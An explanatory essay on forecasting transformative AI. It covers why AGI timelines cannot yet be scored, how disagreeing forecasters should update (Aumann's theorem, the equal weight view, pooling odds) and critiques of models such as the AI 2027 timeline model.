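# How to settle disagreements about AI timelines before the outcome is known

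## Why forecasts of transformative AI cannot simply be scored

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes living standards, economic growth or the prospects of human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and people who study the question professionally give dates decades apart. Many of them forecast a related milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most of the cognitive work a person can. Definitions vary. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*).

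A forecaster's AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI will arrive. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a typical one, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The median is 2034, the date by which he thinks such AI is as likely as not to have arrived. People usually repeat only the median.

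Alexander reaches his dates through two kinds of reasoning. When he considers whether a shortage of computing power around 2028 will slow progress, or whether AI will speed up its own development, he takes the inside view, forecasting from a model of how the thing itself works. When he asks how long AI will take to spread through offices and recalls that the personal computer took about 20 years, he takes the outside view, forecasting from how similar things went in the past. Those past cases, here earlier office technologies, are called the reference class.

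### How forecasters normally settle a dispute

Two people who disagree about next month's inflation figure can easily find out who was right. They agree on a precise question and a closing date, wait for the outcome, and apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number.

Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance that a company will release a certain product by 31 December, and Ben gives 30%. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

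B = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. If the product comes out in time, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, Anna scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.09. Someone who forecasts 50% for everything always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the product comes out, Anna gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and Ben gets ln 0.3 = −1.20, so Anna scores better because her number is closer to zero. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but if Ben had said 0% and the product came out, his logarithmic score would be minus infinity, and no number of later successes could raise his average.

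Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Say Anna believes 70%. If she reports *p*, her expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it rises to 0.30. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the organiser scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, Anna's expected score would be 0.42 if she reported 70% and 0.30 if she reported 100%, so she would do best to overclaim.

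A single score is hard to interpret because questions differ in difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which doesn't demonstrate skill. Comparing forecasters is more informative when they have all answered the same questions, and enough questions for luck to average out.

### Where this breaks down

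The most obvious obstacle is that these forecasts may take decades to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Scores would therefore come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe. A good record on shorter questions is only a partial substitute, and it may be less reliable for AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years, but Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) finds that they were among those who most underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress.

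Forecasts also change before the outcome is known. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016 on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the fourth, conducted in December 2024. The date moved 19 years closer in eight years, and it is unclear which of the two forecasts should be scored.

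Transformative AI also arrives only once, and a single outcome can prove little about whose forecasts to trust. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a milestone called the automated coder as the point where a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August 2026 one of the group's forecasters, Brendan Halstead, told its readers there was a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Suppose a sceptic says 10%, and an observer starts out trusting the two equally. If January 2030 comes without an automated coder, Halstead had given that outcome 40% and the sceptic 90%. The sceptic's logarithmic score is better, −0.11 against −0.92, but after more than three years of waiting the observer should favour the sceptic only by 0.9 to 0.4, or about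 69% to 31%. An arrival before the deadline would be stronger evidence, at six to one in Halstead's favour, but still weaker than a few dozen ordinary questions can provide.

A passed date can mislead in the same way. Some years ago, the median forecast for a "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast and earn scores, was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed and the question stayed open. But a median leaves half the probability for later dates, so the miss is only weak evidence against the crowd's forecast.

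Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A forecaster who bet on that outcome and was right could not collect the winnings, because everyone would be dead.

### Nobody has agreed what would count

Even with patience and many repetitions, scoring needs an event that both parties would agree had happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that prediction markets work only for observable events, because somebody has to pay the winners. AGI may not be observable in this sense.

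The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich is more careful than most about grading himself. He marked his previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he holds that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But he did not define AGI in his latest prediction, so there is nothing to grade it against, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

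Even when experts are given a definition of AGI, they can disagree about whether it has arrived. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed, while 24.3% expected one within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is small, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, if a bet on "AGI by 2026" had come due that week, about a fifth of these researchers would have said that AGI had arrived, and most of the others would have said that it had not.

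The Forecasting Research Institute has put the most effort into defining AGI. Its AGI must be commercially available, outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The Institute proposes that a panel decide by majority vote whether AGI exists. But a footnote on the same page defines the test as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 90% of professionals but not the very best would pass the first test and fail the footnote's.

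### How far apart the forecasts are

The table sets out median dates from 2026, together with the AI Impacts figures, which are older than their publication date suggests.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
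| Metaculus, late October 2026 | First "general" AI | November 2030 |
| Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, from Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI by panel vote, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI by panel vote, if before 2100 | 2050 |
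| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, from Portfolio | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The first and last rows lie 71 years apart, and 56 of those years come from the wording of a single survey. AI Impacts asked about tasks and got 2042; it asked about occupations and got 2098. This is odd, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply they should be able to take over any occupation. The survey's authors can't fully explain the gap either. Respondents apparently pictured something different when they read the word "occupation", and whatever they pictured, it outweighed most of what forecasters argue about. (The sample has its own limits. About one in ten of the invited researchers answered, and the authors suspect that it underweights people at the leading AI companies.)

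Without the 2098 figure, the dates in the table still range from 2027 to 2050, and differences in definition seem to explain less of that spread. Metaculus forecasters expect about three years between "weakly general" and "general" AI. It matters more whether a forecast is about what AI can do or what people use it for. Alexander gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Medians don't strictly add, but his 2034 median for capability suggests a date well into the 2040s for economic use, close to the dates of forecasters who sound far more sceptical.

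Forecasts also depend on conditions that the headline number leaves out. The expert figure of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. The panel's answers therefore imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of that 80%) and a 50% chance by about 2057. These figures are rough because the Institute took the median of each answer separately. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, missing Kokotajlo's dates would not show that he was wrong.

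A large disagreement remains despite all of this. Kokotajlo also forecasts an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a comment under the AI Futures Project's August update quotes his median for it as November 2028. His test requires at least as much skill as the Forecasting Research Institute's, which compares the AI with the 90th percentile rather than with the top. The Institute's test also includes a limit on cost and the need to win a vote, which might add a few years but can hardly add twenty-one. There is a similar gap with the Metaculus question on "general" AI, which includes physical work (assembling a model car from a kit) that the Institute leaves out, yet has a median about sixteen years earlier than the superforecasters'.

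Some of that difference may arise because the forecasts were made at different times. Another reader, commenting under the same AI Futures Project update, puts the Metaculus median for AGI as of 4 September 2026 at February 2033, more than two years later than the figure from late October. The Institute's panel answered in April and May. But Kokotajlo and Lifland published on the same day, using the same definition and a shared model, and were still two years apart. So perhaps two decades of the gap between the camps is disagreement about the world, and most of it would remain even with a better definition.

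### What would count as settling it

Forecasts of transformative AI cannot be scored yet, but a method can still settle a dispute about timelines if it moves both sides toward the truth before the event. If only one side moves, the other may simply have been more stubborn. Movement toward the truth is the hardest to check, because nobody knows the true date yet. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows Kokotajlo and Lifland pushing their AGI dates back during 2025 and pulling them forward again in 2026. Each change may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, but an onlooker could not have told from the change alone whether it brought them closer to the right date. Two camps could also agree on a date between their forecasts and both be wrong. We can therefore trust a method to move people toward the truth only if it has done so on questions whose answers are now known.

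## What the bare fact of disagreement should do to a forecast

The easiest step for two forecasters who disagree is to tell each other their numbers. If one gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and the other gives 10%, each learns something even if neither explains why, since a competent person presumably had reasons for such a different figure. Economists have worked out how far ideal reasoners should revise their forecasts in response, while philosophers disagree about how far ordinary people should.

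### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

A forecaster's prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal, even if their evidence is quite different. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

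The proof starts with all the situations that are possible given only what is common knowledge. If Anna's 60% is common knowledge, she would say 60% in every one of them, whatever private evidence she had there. Someone who knew only that one of these situations was real would therefore also have to say 60%, since the average of 60% across all of them is 60%. By the same reasoning, if Ben's 10% is common knowledge, that person would have to say 10%. With a single shared prior, only one answer can be right, so Anna's and Ben's forecasts cannot differ if both are common knowledge.

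Aumann also gave an example, with four equally likely possibilities, to show that two people can know each other's numbers and still disagree. In a version with cards, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Anna learns only whether it comes from the low pair (1 and 2) or the high pair (3 and 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Anna says 50%, and Ben, who can rule out only the 4, says one third. Each can work out the other's number in advance. They can still disagree because Ben doesn't know that Anna knows his number. He thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Anna would not know whether his number was one third or 100%.

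Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two such people will reach agreement in a finite number of steps if they keep announcing their probabilities and revising them, provided that each could have received only finitely many different pieces of evidence. With the cards, it goes like this:

1. Anna says 50%. Ben learns nothing, because she would say 50% with either pair.
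2. Ben says one third. This rules out the 4, since he would then have said 100%.
3. Anna says 50% again. If she had the high pair, she would now know that the card was the 3 and say 0%, so Ben learns that she has the low pair.
4. Ben says 50%.

Anna kept repeating the same number, and that convinced Ben. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such a standoff can last any number of rounds before it suddenly ends. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that the process has little in common with haggling. Hagglers would have settled between a third and a half, but Ben moved all the way to Anna's number because he asked himself what she must have seen.

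People can agree on a forecast without having used everything they know. In an example from the same review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say one sixth before and after rolling, so they agree. Yet if either announced their roll, the other would know whether the results matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, who can usually work back from a probability to the evidence behind it. People are much worse at this, so two forecasters who both say 2040 may still have a lot of evidence to share.

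### Why people go on disagreeing

Real forecasters do not behave like Anna and Ben, and groups that argued about AI for months hardly converged. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that this reflects badly on the people involved. Most of the theorem's assumptions can be weakened without much effect, even though they look too strong to apply to anybody. For example, if Anna slightly doubts Ben's sincerity, that justifies only a proportionately small difference between their numbers. Lack of time is not much of an excuse either. Cowen and Hanson cite a result from Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, that two ideal reasoners who have exchanged about a thousand bits (some 125 typed characters) have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10%.

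The common prior is the one assumption that matters. Cowen and Hanson think people's priors differ mainly because each person starts out believing he reasons better than others. They mention a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People object to such self-flattery in others, so by their own standards they should avoid it themselves. Cowen and Hanson call disagreement that arises this way dishonest, even when nobody is lying. They also observe that academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with each other, and conclude that people want things besides truth from their beliefs, such as self-confidence or a reputation for originality.

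One test of whether Anna and Ben care only about the truth is whether Anna can predict if Ben's next estimate will be above or below the one she just gave. She should be unable to, because if she could predict that his would be lower even after hearing hers, she should already have lowered her own. Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model, but their forecast dates for the automated coder were two years apart. They would have trouble passing this test, since most readers would expect Lifland's next date to be later than Kokotajlo's again.

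One reply is that rational people may have different priors. Aumann raised this possibility himself, but he did not think that lasting disagreements proved it, since people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Different priors are plausible for AI timelines. Someone who starts from two centuries of fairly steady economic growth and someone who starts from the industrial revolution will read the same benchmark result differently, and it is hard to name evidence that would settle which starting point is right. Cowen and Hanson answer that priors have causes too. If upbringing or chance could just as easily have left Anna with Ben's prior and Ben with hers, she has no good reason to favour the one she got.

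*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) offers another reply. It proves that any finite exchange of probabilities, however odd, could be the start of a conversation between two ideal reasoners with a common prior, unless one claims certainty and the other doesn't agree at once. In one example, the two agree on 25% for four turns and then both jump to 75%. An onlooker therefore can't prove from such a transcript that anyone was irrational. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the proof shows only that some private evidence would explain the conversation, not that such evidence is likely. It also can't explain why people so often know in advance which way their opponents will lean.

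### Pooling 60% and 10%

Even forecasters who want to learn from each other need a rule for combining their numbers. Return to the pair at 60% and 10%, and suppose that both started from a prior of 20% and then saw independent evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The prior of 20% is odds of 1/4. The optimist ended at 60%, or odds of 3/2, so her evidence multiplied the odds by 6. The sceptic ended at 10%, or odds of 1/9, so his evidence multiplied them by 4/9. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would apply both:

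1/4 × 6 × 4/9 = 2/3

Odds of 2/3 are a probability of 40%, whereas the simple average of 60% and 10% is 35%. The average is too low because it ignores that both forecasters started from 20%, and moving from 20% to 60% takes stronger evidence than moving from 20% to 10%. If they had both started from 50%, the same final numbers would combine to 14%, because the sceptic's evidence would have been stronger. Forecasters often publish their final numbers without their priors, so nobody else can do this calculation.

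Whether the forecasters' evidence is independent matters just as much. If both read the same report, both forecasts already reflect it, and multiplying their likelihood ratios counts it twice. Dividing the product by the likelihood ratio of the shared evidence corrects for this.

| What the two have in common | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| A report that doubles the odds | 25% |
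| A report that halves the odds | 57% |
| Everything the sceptic knows | 60% |
| Everything the optimist knows | 10% |

In the last two rows, one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, so the better-informed forecaster should not change their forecast. The average stays at 35% throughout.

Often nobody knows how much two forecasters' evidence overlaps. The review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one flip come up heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. If they saw different flips, their combined evidence should make them 99% sure. If they saw the same flip, they should stay at 90%. If each saw one of two flips at random, and neither knows which one the other saw, the first to hear the other's number should move to about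 94%.

### Who counts as a peer

So far both forecasters have read their evidence correctly. Philosophers have concentrated on disagreements between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, describes two people at a racetrack who each think a different horse won. Until they learn more, both should suspend judgment.

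*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the "equal weight view", that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. Suppose Anna rejects this view and sides with herself whenever she and her peer Ben differ. She will attribute most of their disagreements to his mistakes, and after enough of them she will conclude that she is the better judge without having checked a single answer. Elga thinks this reasoning is absurd, and it is a particular danger with AI timelines, where there may be no answers to check for decades.

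Forecasters can give each other equal weight without averaging. In a formulation quoted in Brian Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Elga asks what probability a person would have given the claim before thinking it through, supposing that the disagreement would turn out as it did. Someone who expected two peers to have independent evidence could arrive at the 40% above. Averaging also has a technical flaw. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, shows that the result can depend on whether people apply equal weight before or after learning something new. Suppose our two forecasters average to 35% and then both see evidence that triples the odds. They end at 62%. If they see the evidence first, they move to 82% and 25%, which average to 53%.

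Kelly's main objection to equal weight is that it can make bad reasoning count as good. Two people who both mistake weak evidence for strong can find that they agree and therefore regard their shared conclusion as reasonable. On his alternative, the total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on other people's opinions of it, so whoever judged the evidence correctly may have to change their mind less. That seems right as a description of what is rational, but it is less useful as advice because both sides in a dispute about timelines believe they judged the evidence correctly.

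David Christensen tries to deal with this through a principle he calls Independence. Under it, Anna must leave out the reasoning she and Ben disagree about when she decides how far to trust him. She can't call him unreliable on the grounds that he expects AGI in 2050 and AGI is obviously coming in 2030, but she can appeal to his training or his past forecasts.

For timelines, these independent grounds favor different groups. Superforecasters have the best general records but a poor recent one on AI. Staff at AI companies see new systems first, but their money and careers depend on those systems. Academic researchers know the technology, though most have never had their forecasts scored. A forecaster can usually find a respectable reason why the people who disagree with him are not quite his peers. Cowen and Hanson warn that people pick whichever test of reliability suits their current argument.

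Elga, who defends equal weight, denies that it would force people to suspend judgment on everything their clever friends dispute. He argues that the parties to a tangled controversy disagree about so many related questions that they don't regard each other as peers. AI timelines fit this description well, since people who disagree about the date also tend to disagree about whether benchmarks measure useful work and whether AI can speed up its own development. But if those disagreements are enough to disqualify an opponent as a peer, equal weight hardly applies to the disputes where people most need it, and each camp can go on ignoring the other.

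### Counting one opinion many times

Many people who state a timeline have borrowed it from someone who seemed to know more instead of working one out themselves. This is sensible for each of them, but it misleads anyone who counts each opinion as a separate estimate.

Suppose one researcher builds a model that raises her forecast from a prior of 20% to 60%, and two colleagues adopt her number. Someone who treats the three forecasts as independent will multiply the prior odds by 6 three times and arrive at 98%. The correct answer is still 60%, because all three forecasts rest on the same model. Now add an independent sceptic who started from the same prior and moved to 10%. Multiplying all four likelihood ratios gives 96%, although the model and the sceptic's evidence together support only 40%. Averaging the four forecasts gives 47.5%, which is still too high but much closer. Averaging is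 therefore safer when nobody knows who copied whom, though multiplying is better if the evidence is known to be independent.

Borrowing of this kind seems to be common. In October 2022, 91 readers of two online forums answered a survey about whose timelines they relied on. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose report estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable. Anyone could take part, so the exact shares mean little. People who think their view is their own may also have built it from Cotra's report by changing a few numbers.

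*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes that people who have no time to form their own view should say whom they are following and how closely, instead of just announcing "median 2040". In one of the post's sample statements, someone has put his own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought, got 2030, and doesn't know whether he accepts all of its assumptions. This is much more useful than "2030" alone. Some forecasters keep two figures, one from their own reasoning and one that takes account of everybody else's, and mostly publish the first so that others don't count the crowd's opinion twice.

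### Planning without choosing a winner

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats disagreement among experts as a reason to stop asking which camp is right. He thinks most people should have a distribution wide enough to give serious weight to both short and long timelines. His own has a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

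His main argument is close to the equal weight view. He writes that a person who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some of his peers see the matter more clearly, when this happens half the time. He adds that famous forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. His median has since moved earlier, which also suggests that nobody should rely too heavily on a single year.

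But disagreement doesn't always justify a wider distribution. If experts have independent evidence, combining it can make a forecast more confident than any of theirs, as with the two people who saw different flips of the coin. A wide mixture of their views makes sense when they interpret much the same evidence differently and nobody can tell whose interpretation is best. This is roughly true of AI timelines, since most of the data are public, so Ord's conclusion is better supported than the general principle behind it.

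Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, and people who already work on AI risk to take on more slow projects. A book, for instance, needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He suspects that people in the field abandon such projects too readily because they plan around a single early date.

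Critics accept the broad distribution but dispute what follows from it. One of them gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five, and argues that most people in the field should still concentrate on short timelines. He thinks that useful work is easier to design for a world that resembles today's, that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Ord partly agrees. He notes that far fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

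The weight this objection deserves depends on the probabilities. Suppose one hour of work helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20%, the first hour is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good when it helps. At the critic's 50%, it only has to do more good than the second, although his milestone is different and probably comes earlier. A planner who sides with neither camp still has to estimate how likely AI is to arrive within five years, which the camps also disagree about.

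## Arguing from explicit models and from past cases

Forecasters who exchange only dates cannot tell why they differ. To find out, each has to write down a model, meaning the quantities the date depends on and a rule for combining them. They can then look for the quantity that produces most of the gap and argue about it. Alternatively, they can take the outside view, which starts from past cases. Both camps in the timelines dispute have tried both approaches, sometimes in public and against each other.

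### Taking a timeline apart

Many recent models start from the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. If an AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, its horizon at 50% reliability is 16 hours.

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, and Anna and Ben agree that AI will transform research once its horizon reaches a work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. Anna expects it to double every four months, as in recent years, so she predicts 28 months. Ben trusts the longer record, in which it doubled every seven months, so he predicts 49 months.

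In practice people also disagree about which horizon is enough. The physicist and blogger titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, describes two forecasters who shared a model and a milestone but not a threshold. Nikola Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would do, while Eli Lifland required 10 years, partly because he doubted that METR's tasks were realistic. Starting from 16 hours, their thresholds and the work-year give these waiting times:

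| Horizon needed | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 4.0 | 16 months | 28 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

If Anna combines the low threshold with fast doubling and Ben does the opposite, they are 56 months apart. To see what they should argue about, they can swap one input at a time. With Ben's doubling time, Anna's 16 months become 28. With his threshold, they become 41. Swapping from Ben's side gives the same ranking, so they should start with the threshold, even though the speed of progress gets most of the attention. (The two swaps don't add up to 56, because the inputs multiply each other.)

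They may also disagree about how closely the test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks tend to have clear instructions and a way to check the answer, which most office projects lack. The people METR timed, as titotal points out, were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. Experts familiar with the tasks would have finished faster, so the AI's horizon measured against them would be shorter.

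Suppose an AI's horizon on real projects is only a tenth of its horizon on the tests. Reaching a given horizon on real projects then takes 3.3 more doublings than reaching it on the tests, which adds only 13 months at Anna's pace and 23 at Ben's. The gap matters much more if it is widening. If the horizon on real work doubles only every 14 months, seven doublings take more than eight years. Anna and Ben would therefore learn more from how the gap has changed than from its present size.

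### Two colleagues at Epoch AI

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett came close to this procedure in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a March 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*. Both then worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their milestone was the first time economic growth exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

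Most of this gap came from disagreement about how quickly AI capabilities will advance. Erdil thought AI was about 30 years from being able to do any job that could in principle be done remotely, and he expected fast growth only five years after that. Barnett expected the necessary capabilities in 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner. Both expected most of the economic value to come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy rather than from a few brilliant artificial scientists.

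Barnett then extrapolated simply from past progress. AI had mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s and language in the early 2020s, and it was now mastering mathematics and reasoning. If three or four such abilities were still missing, AI would gain them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that computing power was a better yardstick than years. Those three advances had taken roughly nine orders of magnitude of growth in training computation, a factor of a billion. He expected a little over three more orders of magnitude by 2030, after which growth would have to slow because of the expense. That would be enough for about one more ability, and he doubted that it would be agency, by which he meant carrying out a plan and adapting it when something unexpected happens.

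Barnett agreed that this was a good point, and said they seemed to be using the same model with different parameters. Both thought a breakthrough was more likely in the next few years than in any later period of the same length, because computing power was growing so fast. Erdil's median was 30 years away, but he still gave about a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by the end of the decade.

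They traced much of the remaining disagreement to transfer learning, the extent to which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Erdil cited a puzzle in which an AI must find a password in one of 16 numbered files and pays for every file it opens. The instructions say that if a file is empty, all lower-numbered files are empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models Erdil had seen opened files at random. Barnett answered that people keep proposing tests that AI fails at first and later passes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from little better than guessing to beating the human experts within a year.

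Neither example could settle the disagreement. Erdil predicted that developers would get AIs to solve individual puzzles, but that AIs would still fail at others that are no harder for a person, so an AI that finds the password is consistent with both views. Barnett accepted every limitation Erdil described but still expected developers to overcome them, because he had been even more surprised by how much transfer there had already been.

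Erdil had already shortened his timeline for remote work from 40 years to 30 since a written dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2023. The main reason was new evidence about AI revenue, a kind of evidence he had committed himself on in advance. He had expected the leading AI companies to need about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 he thought they would get there by 2028 or 2029.

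Barnett asked why Erdil didn't revise all the way at once if every revision went in the same direction. His question is a version of the test from the previous section, that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a truth-seeker's next revision. Erdil said that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. Before either knew much about AI, Erdil had expected growth of 30% a year in about 200 years, and Barnett had expected it late in the 21st century. Barnett suggested that they might have started from different priors and responded to the evidence in the same way since. If so, part of the gap between their forecasts dates from before either had a model.

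### titotal against the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. A supplement contained the timeline model that Lifland and Jurkovic used to forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The computational physicist titotal read the model's code and published a critique nearly as long as the supplement.

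His main target was the shape of the growth curve. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the superexponential curve, the time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is

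T(n) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond, and whether AI needs a horizon of a month or a trillion years. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

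The choice of curve also hides the disagreement about thresholds. With constant doubling, an AI takes 45 months to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months and 73 months to reach Lifland's 10 years. On the superexponential curve it takes 29 and 37. A difference of more than two years shrinks to eight months because of an assumption to which the original model attached no uncertainty at all. (These figures leave out a further acceleration that the model added for AI helping with AI research.)

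The supplement gave several reasons for expecting accelerating growth, including that going from week-long to year-long tasks may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials and examples for short tasks than for long ones. Another reason was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. He showed that this counted against acceleration, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and the forecasters dropped the argument.

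He also ran the model backwards. By his calculation, it implied that help from AI made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. A model of how AI speeds up research should at least match its builder's view of the last three years, and checking this requires no knowledge of the future.

To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, none of which he endorsed. Each fits METR's 11 data points if one accepts a plausible excuse for the points it misses.

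| Assumption about growth | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually speeds up | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
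| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Mid-2026 has passed, and in August the AI Futures Project was still forecasting when the automated coder would arrive. That counts against the two fastest curves. The other four still range from arrival next year to no arrival at all.

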